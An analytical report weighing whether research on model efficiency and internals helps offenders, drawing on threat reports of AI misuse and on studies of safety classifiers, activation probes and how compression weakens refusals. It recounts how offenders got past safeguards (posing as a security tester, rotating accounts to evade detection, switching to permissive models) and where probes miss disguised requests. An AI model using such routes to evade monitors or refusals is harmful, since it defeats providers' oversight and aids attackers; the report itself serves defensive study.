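Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figures partly to counting all the tokens a test uses. This may not explain much of the gap, because Epoch AI also checked six trends in the cost of running a test and found falls similar to those in price per token. Where the two measures differed most, the cost of running the test fell 200-fold a year and the price per token fell 400-fold. The gap probably also reflects the different periods studied and the much larger number of models per benchmark that Gundlach and colleagues used.

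How fast prices fall also depends on how good a model the user needs. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest-scoring group of models but only 1.7 for the lowest. Simple uses of AI, including harmful ones, may therefore be getting cheaper quite slowly, though they were already cheap.

Epoch AI estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. But *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes the rate for pretraining, the main stage of training, as close to the threefold rate for inference. Whether training and inference are improving equally fast therefore depends on which training estimate is used. The inference figures are the relevant ones for a small operator running a downloaded model, since someone else has paid for the training.

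Gundlach and colleagues also measured how fast scores rise when the cost of running the test stays the same, which is close to the performance effect. For the models in their main fits, the GPQA Diamond trend would take a score of 50 per cent to about 79 per cent in a year if spending could change, but only to about 66 per cent at constant cost. For AIME the figures are 93 and 90 per cent. The cost of running the best model on these tests grew by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. An operator on a small budget can therefore get last year's performance for much less money, but will find the best new models harder to afford.

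### Converting a saving into time

These trends allow a rough answer to how much a single finding matters: how long would an operator have to wait for ordinary progress to deliver the same saving? If costs fall by a factor g each year, a task that costs C today will cost C · g^(−t) after t years. A finding that saves a share s brings the cost down to (1 − s) · C immediately. Setting the two equal gives

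t = ln(1 / (1 − s)) / ln(g)

The table gives the answer in days for the threefold, tenfold and fiftyfold rates.

| Saving | Costs fall 3 times a year | 10 times a year | 50 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35 | 17 | 10 |
| 30% | 119 | 57 | 33 |
| 50% | 230 | 110 | 65 |

A 30 per cent saving is equivalent to about 3.9 months of progress at the slowest of these rates, the threefold one, and about a month at the fastest. The threefold rate is the most suitable for someone who already owns a chip, because cheaper new hardware and lower provider margins don't reduce their costs. The confidence interval on the GPQA Diamond estimate puts the 3.9-month figure between about two and ten months. At the 1.7-fold rate for the weakest models, the figure would be eight months.

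The 3.9 months happens to be close to the four-month lag of open-weight models, but a saving can't offset the lag. It makes an existing model cheaper to run but doesn't give anyone access to a model its developer has kept closed.

The formula also doesn't measure how long the advantage lasts. The advantage ends once someone else would have published an equivalent method. If nobody else would have published one, and the finding combines fully with later improvements, every later cost level arrives 3.9 months earlier. Most findings probably have a smaller effect.

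Many operators could save as much by changing their software. In *The Cost of Context*, Ruf and Detyniecki (2026) ran models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on an A100, using either a standard library or vLLM, which manages memory more efficiently. The 8-billion-parameter Llama took 25.5 seconds and 7,600 joules to process a prompt of about 112,000 tokens with the standard library, but 3.5 seconds and 1,005 joules with vLLM. For generating text, the standard library used 1.5 to 2.6 times as much energy per token as vLLM, so switching would save 33 to 62 per cent of that energy. They tested one request at a time and measured energy rather than money, but an operator who hasn't made this switch has little reason to start with research on model internals.

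### Is the trend made of such findings?

A serious objection to this comparison is that the yearly fall in cost is itself the combined result of many findings, each small beside the total. Roughly three independent savings of 30 per cent would account for a year of threefold progress (ln 3 / ln(1/0.7) ≈ 3.1). If every researcher published on the grounds that their own result was worth only a few months of progress, costs would keep falling just as fast and dangerous capabilities would keep spreading.

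Comparing one finding with the trend cannot show that efficiency research as a whole is harmless, and a 30 per cent saving that combined fully with other methods would be a substantial share of a year's progress. But a researcher deciding whether to publish needs to know how much slower the trend would be without their result. The difference is usually smaller than the headline saving because methods overlap. For instance, removing layers from a model already stored at 4 bits saved less than one additional gigabyte. Someone else may also find the same method, which would reduce the difference further.

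The objection is stronger against a whole field, because its members can't all rely on someone else to make the same discoveries. Suppose findings about model internals account for a share q of the progress in reducing costs, measured on a logarithmic scale. A fall in cost that takes T years with these findings would take T / (1 − q) years without them. If the fall takes five years with them, the delay without them would be about three months if q were 5 per cent and 15 months if it were 20 per cent.

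Nobody seems to have measured q, but it is probably nearer the lower figure, given what "algorithmic progress" includes. Gundlach and colleagues use the term, which they take from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), to mean the fall in the number of operations needed for a given task. That fall can come from better training data, mixture-of-experts designs, or distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, and none of these obviously depends on studying the internals of trained models. Safety researchers produce only part of the work on internals, so the delay would be even shorter if only they stopped publishing.

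### When a small saving crosses a memory limit

Converting savings into time assumes that cheaper is simply better by degrees. Memory can be different, because a model either fits on a device or doesn't. A model with 8 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each needs

8 billion × 4 bits / 8 bits per byte = 4 gigabytes

for its weights. If someone removes a quarter of the parameters, it needs 3 gigabytes. At a threefold yearly rate the formula values this saving at only about three months, but for the owner of a particular device it may decide whether the model runs at all.

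A laptop with 4 gigabytes of free memory cannot run the intact 8-billion-parameter Llama, because the weights fill the memory and leave no room for the key-value cache. Removing 8 of the 32 layers reduces the weights to about 3.1 gigabytes. The cache for a text of 8,000 tokens takes about 0.8 gigabytes more, so the model just fits if the software itself needs almost no memory. Neither version runs with 3 gigabytes free, and both run with 8, so only devices within a narrow range of memory sizes gain the ability to run the model.

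Even within that range, the operator has alternatives to pruning. Storing the intact model at 3 bits per parameter would also reduce the weights to 3 gigabytes, with some loss of quality. The operator could instead choose a newer, smaller model. In Epoch AI's data on models for gaming cards, the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, released in July 2024, scored 26 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a science test. About a year later, Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, with half as many parameters, scored 61 per cent, and it would need only 2 gigabytes at 4 bits. The gain was much smaller on MMLU-Pro, a broader test, from 48 to 52 per cent, so the overall improvement may be smaller than the science scores suggest. Still, the smaller model did better on both tests, whereas removing a quarter of Llama's layers sharply reduces its ability to solve maths problems and write programs.

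## Reports of misuse: is computing cost what limits harmful systems?

Cheaper computing matters to an offender only in proportion to what computing contributes to the cost of the whole operation. If computing makes up a share c of the total, and a method saves a share s of the computing, then

fall in total cost = c × s

In the earlier example of a fraud operation, computing makes up 10 per cent of the total cost (c), so a 30 per cent saving on computing (s) lowers the total by 3 per cent. Even free computing could lower it by no more than 10 per cent. With the 3 per cent saving, an offender who picks targets by expected return would add only those whose expected return had fallen short of their cost by 3 per cent or less.

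Offenders don't publish what they spend, so outsiders can only guess at c for a real operation. The closest thing to evidence is threat reports, in which AI companies and security agencies describe misuse they have found. These reports usually identify the model an offender used, and some describe what hindered the offender.

### Labour and skill in computer intrusions

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002. It described the campaign in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, the Chinese state-sponsored group targeted about 30 organisations, and Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work independently. The group got past Claude's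 safeguards by posing as a security company testing defences.

Claude runs on machines its provider controls, so the provider can monitor its use and cut off access. A state-backed group could presumably have afforded its own chips and run an open-weight model without that oversight, but it chose Claude, probably for its better performance. Claude sometimes invented login details that didn't work, so people had to check its results. A cheaper model would not have solved that problem and might well have made it worse.

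Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. It says that computer intrusions have historically been limited by the supply of working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) and of people skilled enough to use them, and it doesn't list computing as a limit. One Chinese-speaking group, two of whose members were undergraduates, had AI agents search network equipment for flaws and collected more than a dozen possible new ones in a month. A single French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations and got inside at least 14. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware written by AI.

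In all these cases the model supplied skilled labour, which used to be the scarce part. That also means c won't stay where it was. Suppose an intrusion campaign costs 100 units, of which 80 are wages and 5 are computing. Agents then take over nine tenths of the human work and use four times as much computing:

| Cost | Before agents | With agents | With agents and a 30% saving on computing |
|---|---|---|---|
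| Wages | 80 | 8 | 8 |
| Computing | 5 | 20 | 14 |
| Servers, accounts and other costs | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 43 | 37 |

Computing's share of the total cost rises from 5 to 47 per cent, so the same 30 per cent saving on computing now lowers the total by 14 per cent instead of 1.5. The figures are invented, but the direction of the change follows from what Anthropic describes, including agents that worked while their owners were away and others that rebuilt malware whenever a security product detected it. Most of the reduction still comes from replacing people (57 units, against 6 from the saving on computing). But an offender who has already replaced them has good reason to care about efficiency, and a low estimate of c taken from older operations would not reflect this.

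### Computing that somebody else pays for

Many of these offenders don't pay for their computing. A program needs an API key, a secret code linked to a customer's account, to use a hosted model, and anyone who steals the key can use the model at that customer's expense. The French-speaking activist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. Criminals whom Anthropic associates with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money for it, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

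Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes other ways to avoid paying. Offenders pool accounts at several providers, share the costs, and open new accounts in bulk to get more free trials. The group, which tracks hackers, notes that criminals and state-backed groups still use commercial models, even though sellers on criminal forums offer their own AI tools.

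For someone who pays nothing, c is zero and greater efficiency saves no money. The same facts could also suggest that cost does limit misuse, since people don't usually steal things they have no use for. There is plainly a market for cheap access. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised discounted Claude, passed its customers' requests to a different model, and stole their login details.

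But thieves have other reasons to steal a key. Anthropic says they can resell it, run attacks with it, and hide behind its rightful owner. Resellers also serve people in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The thefts therefore show that offenders value access to these models, but we can't tell from them how much of that value comes from saving money.

The reports also show which models offenders want. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, none of which worked. This person had a supply of stolen keys and was looking for a more capable model rather than a cheaper one. Running models more efficiently may let a thief get more use out of each key, but only if the provider also raises its usage limits.

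### A fraud that ran on conversation

Chat fraud requires a lot of text, so it is a good place to look for high computing costs. Anthropic describes a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps, presented them as fully human, and used Claude to play more than 4,700 fake personas. In two weeks of April 2026, these personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users, an average of at most about 94 messages per user.

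As a rough estimate, if Claude read 2,000 tokens of instructions and earlier conversation for every message and wrote 50, it processed 4.8 billion tokens over the two weeks. At Mistral's $2.10 per million output tokens, that would have cost about $10,000, or 40 cents per user. This overstates the bill at Mistral's prices, because providers charge less for reading than for writing. At the small Llama model's 20 cents per million, the total would have been under $1,000. The studio bought its access to Claude through resellers, so what it paid could be quite different.

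Human writers would have cost more, about $23,600 even at one cent per message. A 30 per cent saving on the higher computing estimate would be worth $3,000 over the two weeks. A business of this size would presumably welcome that saving, but it seems unlikely to have depended on it.

The studio still needed real people for about a quarter of its profiles. These paid workers made the live video calls and followed users on social media so that the apps looked genuine. If the studio spent a 30 per cent saving on 43 per cent more messages, it would have to recruit 43 per cent more workers to keep the same mix of real and invented profiles. It would also have to find the extra users and get more apps past the app stores' reviewers.

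The operation had also already cut its computing costs in an obvious way, by giving easier work to a smaller model. Claude held the autonomous conversations, while a small model from another company suggested short replies for the workers to tap.

### Propaganda: cheap text and scarce audiences

In an early study of the cost of propaganda, *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023), Micah Musser compared paying people to write posts with paying them to check a model's posts and discard the bad ones. He estimated that a model would save money even if only about a quarter of its output was usable, and that a very reliable one could cut the cost of producing content by up to 70 per cent. His method of calculation still applies, although the models he considered are long out of date.

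A simplified version shows where the money goes:

cost per usable post = (cost of checking + cost of computing) / share of posts that are usable

If a worker earns $20 an hour and needs five minutes to write a post or one minute to check one, writing costs $1.67 per post and checking costs 33 cents. Computing for a 300-token post costs about 0.06 cents at Mistral's price. If three quarters of the model's posts are usable, each usable one costs about 45 cents, 73 per cent less than writing one by hand. Computing accounts for 0.2 per cent of that cost, so making it 30 per cent cheaper would lower the cost of a post by 0.06 per cent.

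An operator who skips the checking removes most of the remaining labour, and then computing is nearly all that producing the text costs. But the text still has to reach somebody. The nine propaganda operations in Anthropic's 2026 report had very uneven success at this. Anthropic rates reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (a single community on one platform) to six. Five of the cases show the range:

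| Operation | Output or equipment | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| One person in Kenya | Posts in batches of 50 | 1 |
| French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles, about 70 false news sites, over 250 commenting accounts | 2 |
| Turkish company targeting Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts and a false news site | 2 |
| One person in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | 3 |
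| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Daily material for an FM radio station | 4 |

The operation with the highest rating had a radio station. The French agency published in about 20 languages, and most of its articles drew little visible response. If its articles averaged 1,500 tokens, writing them all would have cost $28 at Mistral's price, and cutting that by 30 per cent would have saved about $8. Registering 70 web addresses probably cost several hundred dollars.

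Fake accounts also need maintenance. The Turkish company's software had to make each account behave like a real person for a while before using it, and to keep changing its internet address. An Iranian network paid to promote its material on more than 100 channels. Skipping some of a model's layers would not reduce any of this work or spending.

In the Bangladeshi case, the whole output comes, by any reasonable guess about length, to a few hundred thousand tokens, worth perhaps a dollar. Yet the operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts, which Anthropic attributes to an effort to avoid usage limits and detection. The obstacle was the provider's rules. An open-weight model on a home computer has no such rules, so this is the kind of person who might benefit if good local models became easier to run. The operator could already have done the job locally for almost nothing, but evidently didn't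 think it worth the trouble or didn't like the Bengali that such models wrote.

Google's group found that people running these campaigns had become better at building tools, but it similarly reported that their attempts to use Gemini, Google's family of models, had produced no "breakthrough capabilities".

### Malware that consults a model

Most of the offenders described so far used a model to prepare or direct an operation. A few have written malware that queries a model while running on the victim's device. The model's size could matter for such malware even if its price doesn't, because the program must either reach a model over the internet or include one.

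Ukraine's national computer emergency team found the malicious program LameHug on 10 July 2025, in emails to government bodies. According to Security Affairs' *LameHug*, the team linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group associated with Russia. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods, records that LameHug used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct to generate short Windows commands, then ran them to collect files. The model is open-weight and has 32 billion parameters, but LameHug used a copy hosted by Hugging Face, a company that distributes and runs such models.

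This took very little computing. A command of 50 tokens takes about 3.2 trillion operations by the usual rule, and a single data-centre chip serving one user could produce it in about a second. Even at Mistral's price, it would cost around a hundredth of a cent, so no efficiency method would have changed what APT28 could afford.

Including the model in the malware would have been harder. At 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up 16 gigabytes, which is a lot to copy unnoticed onto a government computer that may not be able to run it. Removing a quarter of the layers would still leave roughly 12 gigabytes, which is no more practical. A model with one billion parameters would need only half a gigabyte, but it would write less reliable commands. Malware that carries its own model therefore depends mainly on how good very small models become.

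By November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) was reporting malware of this type in active operations. Larsen's *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* names the APT28 program, which Google calls PROMPTSTEAL, among the first examples seen in live use. Later examples still called hosted models. PROMPTSPY, a program that takes over Android phones, sends a description of the screen to one of Google's smallest Gemini models and receives instructions on where to tap. Its makers designed it so that its API keys could be replaced remotely, presumably because they expected Google to block the keys. Google has since disabled the accounts and other resources behind it.

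The main weakness of such programs is that a provider that notices their traffic can cut off the model, leaving LameHug and PROMPTSPY without the part that makes their decisions. Running the model on the device would remove that weakness, so a finding that shrank models without making them less capable could help malware authors. The benefit would be independence from a provider rather than a lower bill, so c × s doesn't capture it.

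In August 2025 the security company ESET announced what seemed to be an example, ransomware called PromptLock that used an open-weight model from OpenAI through software for running models on one's own hardware. Researchers at New York University then explained that it was their prototype and that no criminal had used it. They estimated that a complete attack used about 23,000 tokens, which would cost 70 cents at the prices of leading hosted models. Saving 21 cents of that would be negligible next to any plausible ransom. PromptLock does show that an open-weight model can direct such an attack, so the absence of criminal examples probably has more to do with convenience than with feasibility.

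### A model on board a drone

The clearest case of tight hardware limits in Anthropic's 2026 report is a swarm of attack drones. A small team in Russia, which Anthropic believes to be freelancers and not a state body, used Claude to write the swarm's software. Each drone was designed to carry a small language model that would choose between attacking, observing and returning. The team loaded some of the software onto circuit boards and tested the swarm in simulation.

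A drone has little memory and a small battery, and it can't rely on a connection to a data centre when an opponent is jamming its signals. Its designers can't overcome these limits with a stolen API key. A method that let a better model run on the same board would give them something they couldn't simply buy, so drones support the concern about efficiency more strongly than any example from fraud or propaganda.

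It is hard to tell how favourable this case is, because Anthropic doesn't report which model the team chose or whether its size caused difficulties. The language model was also only one component of the system, which used separate software to recognise targets and steer. Makers of phones, cars and household devices also want small, capable models and spend far more on them, so a team like this could probably wait and download a better one.

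### Biology: practical skill and access

Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in biology in February 2026. They gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that together resembled part of the work of constructing a virus. One group could use language models from mid-2025, while the other had only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The group with models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, so a modest benefit remains possible.

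The participants had free access to the models and nearly all of them still failed, so the price of tokens wasn't what stopped them. The trial can't show how much newer models would help novices, and it has little bearing on trained scientists, who already have the practical skills.

In Anthropic's cases involving scientists, the obstacle was access to models. One researcher, in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer its models, spent several weeks planning work with bird flu. The company's filters blocked such requests on its stronger models, so the researcher used two weaker ones, and Anthropic judges that the help was mostly clerical. In another case, a platform for life scientists forwarded requests to a competitor's more permissive model if Claude would refuse them. Anthropic doesn't claim that these scientists intended harm, but their behaviour suggests that people refused by one hosted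 model try another hosted model first.

### What providers can and cannot see

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies observing their own services. In a separate analysis, Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3 per cent of these accounts used AI for offensive tools such as malware. The sample includes only users of hosted models, because a company cannot ban people from a model they run on their own computers.

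The distortion can be very large. Suppose that 1,000 harmful operations use hosted models and another 1,000 use local ones. If investigators find 10 per cent of the hosted operations and 0.5 per cent of the local ones, they will report 100 and 5. A reader would conclude that about 95 per cent of harmful operations use hosted models, when the true figure is half.

Some use of local models is discovered, mostly by accident. A consultant used Claude to build Mali's state intelligence service a surveillance system designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local models, so banning the consultant had no effect on it. A Chinese military researcher connected targeting software to a model on an internal network. Anthropic learned of both cases only because the builders had also used Claude, and its report would not have included someone who used only local models.

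The bias is weaker for malware, because investigators can examine a program found on a victim's machine and see which model it calls. A national agency, not the company that hosted the model, brought LameHug to light this way. The bias is strongest for text and code, which can seldom be traced to their source. Google's group found an exploit for a previously unknown flaw and was highly confident that criminals had developed it with an AI model. The group didn't think the model was Gemini, but it couldn't tell from the code which model had been used or whose hardware it had run on.

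A second kind of selection bears more directly on computing costs. Threat reports describe people who managed to mount an operation, because those who gave up over the cost of computing left nothing for investigators to find. The reports can therefore show that computing didn't stop the offenders they describe, but we can't use them to count the people whom the access effect would let in. There are probably few such people in simple fraud and propaganda, and more among those who want to run agents but have neither a stolen key nor state backing.

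Anthropic also says it chose its cases because they were notable and new, so they do not show what ordinary misuse looks like. They would leave out someone who runs a small model at home to write routine scam emails, because Anthropic could not see that use and it would not be notable. That person could use a published pruning method to save part of their electricity bill.

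## Tests of safeguards: what the same knowledge gives to defenders

A company that serves a model can check conversations for harmful requests and block the answers. It usually does this by running a second language model as a classifier, which takes extra computing power. The classifiers that Anthropic's researchers described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent and made it refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary conversations. Research on model internals has since greatly reduced the computing power that such checks need. This is a benefit to weigh against the risk of making misuse more efficient.

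### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations, the numbers in its internal vectors, as input. The simplest kind computes

probability of harm = σ(w · h + b)

where h is a token's vector at some layer and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Researchers fit w and b to examples that they have labelled harmful or harmless. The tuned lens also learns from intermediate vectors, but it predicts the next token, while a probe predicts a label.

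A probe needs little extra computation because the model has already computed h to answer the user. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, a probe that uses all 32 layers takes 2 × 32 × 4,096 operations per token, or about 262,000, compared with 15 billion for the model. A separate classifier with one billion parameters would take about 2 billion operations per token, or 13 per cent of the model's own. It would also have to process the whole conversation from the beginning and keep its own parameters in memory.

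A probe can detect information only if the activations contain it in a form the probe can pick out. As Barez and colleagues point out, a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses that information. This hardly matters to a provider who wants to catch harmful requests, as long as the probe's score is reliable.

### Reusing the main model's computation

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared probes with separate classifiers of several sizes. They trained both on about 70,000 artificial prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. The test set had about 6,500 harmful prompts, including 2,500 that testers had written to get past other classifiers. The researchers measured how many of the harmful prompts each method caught when it wrongly flagged between 0.1 and 10 per cent of harmless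 ones.

A probe gives a result for every token, so the researchers needed a way to combine them. Averaging over the whole prompt works badly when only a small part is harmful. Suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens, of which 20 consecutive ones score 0.9 and the rest 0.05. The average score is 0.052, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The researchers therefore also tried a running average:

new running score = ½ · current token's score + ½ · previous running score

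The prompt's final score is the highest value this reaches, which in the example is about 0.9.

They also tried adding a question about harmfulness to the end of the prompt and applying the probe to the last token. A fourth method retrains a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier and reuses everything the earlier layers computed.

| Method | Added computation (% of the main model) | Detection compared with separate classifiers |
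|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over tokens | 0.1 | Worse than one costing 0.6% |
| Probe, running average | 0.1 | Between those costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question | 3 | Between those costing 2% and 9% |
| Retrained last layer | 4.25 | About the same as one costing 25% |

Anthropic keeps the model's architecture confidential, so the figures of 0.1 and 4.25 per cent are illustrative.

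The retrained layer uses a finding about where information sits in the model. In early experiments, probes worked about equally well right up to the last layer, which suggested that the classifier could share nearly all of the main model's computation. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers was not clearly better than retraining one.

A provider can save more by using a cheap classifier to decide which prompts need an expensive one:

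total cost = cost of first stage + f · cost of second stage

Here f is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on. Suppose a probe uses 0.1 per cent of the main model's compute and passes on 5 per cent of harmless prompts to a classifier as large as the main model. The two stages together then use 5.1 per cent of the compute needed to run the classifier on every harmless prompt. The researchers found that such combinations could cut compute more than tenfold with little loss of detection. But nobody had tried to break these classifiers, and the second stage can't catch a harmful prompt that the first stage fails to pass on.

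### The production system at Anthropic

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested their classifiers against people trying to defeat them. The testers looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers counted it as a serious failure of the classifiers if a method got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

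| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious failures found | Real queries refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073 |
| One classifier for prompt and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050 |

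In the last system, a probe checks every conversation with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model writes. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier also checks the conversation, and the final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. In a month-long test on real traffic from 1 December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5 per cent of the traffic to the classifier.

Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the added computation at about 1 per cent. This fits the table, since 3.5 per cent of the original 23.7 is about 0.8. By the same arithmetic, a provider that spends $100 on running its model would have spent $23.70 on the first-generation classifiers, $6.60 on the two-stage system without a probe, and 80 cents on the two-stage system with one. About $17 of the saving came from newer classifier models, better software and the two-stage design. The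 probe saved about $6 more, which is nearly nine tenths of the remaining $6.60.

The table is much weaker evidence that the probe improved protection. If attempts were independent and the last system failed as often per attempt as the first generation, testers would still have had about a 12 per cent chance of finding at most one serious failure in 198,000 attempts. If it failed as often as the two-stage system without a probe, the chance would have been about 50 per cent. The systems also guarded different models.

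A separate test on about 7,000 recorded attempts gives better evidence. When every classifier was set to refuse 0.1 per cent of ordinary conversations, the probe almost matched the classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Combining the two worked better than either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which could inconvenience biologists.

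The probe worked best when it used every layer, with about 1.4 per cent of harmful attempts getting through, and it did worse with fewer. Each layer adds a few thousand operations to the probe, so its builder can include them all without finding out which ones matter. An engineer pruning a model does have to find out, because each layer kept adds to the computation the model needs. This safeguard therefore draws heavily on the study of activations but little on findings about which layers matter most.

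### Unfamiliar inputs and the probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, studied how well probes work on inputs unlike their training data. Their probes use the activations of one layer near the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, as well as on conversations and disguised requests.

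The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts each method flagged and the percentage of harmful ones it missed. The chosen probe computes a weighted average for each run of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

| Method | Flagged: short, ordinary | Flagged: long, ordinary | Flagged: security conversations | Missed: short | Missed: long | Missed: disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over tokens | 1.1 | 0.5 | 8.2 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 47.6 |
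| Probe, running average | 1.0 | 13.6 | 75.4 | 11.4 | 1.7 | 14.2 |
| Chosen probe | 0.7 | 1.2 | 11.5 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.3 | 0.7 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 20.7 |

The simple average fails almost completely on long prompts, for the reason given earlier. The running average fixes this but flags far more harmless text, because a long prompt creates many more chances for a high score. Kramár and colleagues also got good results by training a probe on long prompts, but this took 22 times as much compute. Their chosen design did nearly as well when trained only on short prompts.

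Harmful requests are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is harmful and the chosen probe performs as well on all prompts as it did on short ones. Out of a million prompts, the probe would catch about 91 of the 100 harmful ones and flag about 7,000 harmless ones, so only about 1 alarm in 78 would be correct. A provider could hardly block everything the probe flags, but it could feasibly check those prompts again with a larger model.

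Kramár and colleagues tested this too. Their probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model classifier. When they sent the 8 per cent of prompts with the least certain scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combined error was lower than for either method alone, though the error bars are wide and mostly overlap. The combined error also counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a provider with other priorities might prefer a different method.

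Google has put probes of this kind into public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence. The chosen probe missed more than two fifths of the disguised requests, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. The probes also check only what users send, so they can't catch harmful content that first appears in the model's answer.

### Whether safety behaviour survives compression

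Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, then other people compress them by storing the parameters in fewer bits or removing layers. If a compressed model still writes well, they may assume it still refuses as before. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested this assumption on 51 versions of six models with up to 7 billion parameters, stored at different levels of precision.

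In nine versions, quality scores stayed within two points of the original or improved, but refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. A tenth version narrowly missed this quality limit. Versions with about five or more bits per parameter hardly changed. At four bits, the result depended heavily on the model and the compression method, with some versions nearly unaffected and others refusing far less. Two language models judged the answers without human checks, but switching judges didn't change the classification of any of the ten.

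*The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) also found that refusals weakened when models were reduced to four-bit precision and when 10 to 20 per cent of their individual weights were removed, which is called pruning. The size of the effect differed between model families. Pruning may damage safety training more than lower precision does, as it often did in a 2024 study by Hong and colleagues cited in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026).

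Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. They gave each model 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones, and averaged the share of harmful prompts it refused with the share of harmless ones it answered. A model that never refuses scores 0.5 on this measure, as does one that always refuses, so they also computed

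share retained = (score after pruning − 0.5) / (score before pruning − 0.5)

The Llama model's score fell from 0.83 to about 0.63. It kept three quarters of its original score but only 39 per cent of its advantage over a model that treats every prompt the same. The four models kept between 29 and 64 per cent of that advantage.

Safety held up better than some other abilities. Before further training, the pruned models kept at most 7 per cent of their original scores in maths and in calling external software, which AI agents need to do constantly. An offender who removes this many layers to run agents more cheaply would probably get agents that don't work, unless they can repair the damage.

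A compressed model can also seem safer than it is. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studied models that take images as well as text. It found that heavily pruned models gave fewer harmful answers partly because more of their answers were incoherent. Testers should therefore count refusals separately from incoherent answers, since further training might make the model coherent again without restoring its refusals.

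### Using knowledge of the removed parts to choose tests

An auditor can't test everything, so a record of which parts of a model someone removed could help them decide what to test. Shrestha and colleagues linked certain layers to arithmetic and code. If researchers had similarly linked other layers to refusal, an auditor would run more refusal tests on a version of the model without those layers.

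The same reasoning applies to other ways of saving computation. With StreamingLLM, a model loses any safety instructions that drop out of its window, so an auditor should repeat harmful requests late in a long conversation. Changing a model's layers or precision also changes the activations that its provider's probes depend on, so the provider should test the probes again.

Dhoka and colleagues offer some help when no such record exists. They found that six abilities broke in a similar order across their four models, with an agreement of 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement fell to 0.62 after they corrected for scores that a model could get by chance. Software calls and maths were still among the worst affected in every model, but the order of the rest, including safety, varied, so an auditor who saw refusals survive in one model family couldn't assume they would survive in another.

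The vision-language study also provides direct evidence that location can be a poor guide to safety. The researchers identified 30 components that seemed critical for refusal. In a heavily pruned model, removing these left a proper refusal rate of 32.5 per cent, while removing components at random left 32.6 per cent. Refusal seems to be spread widely enough that other components can also produce it.

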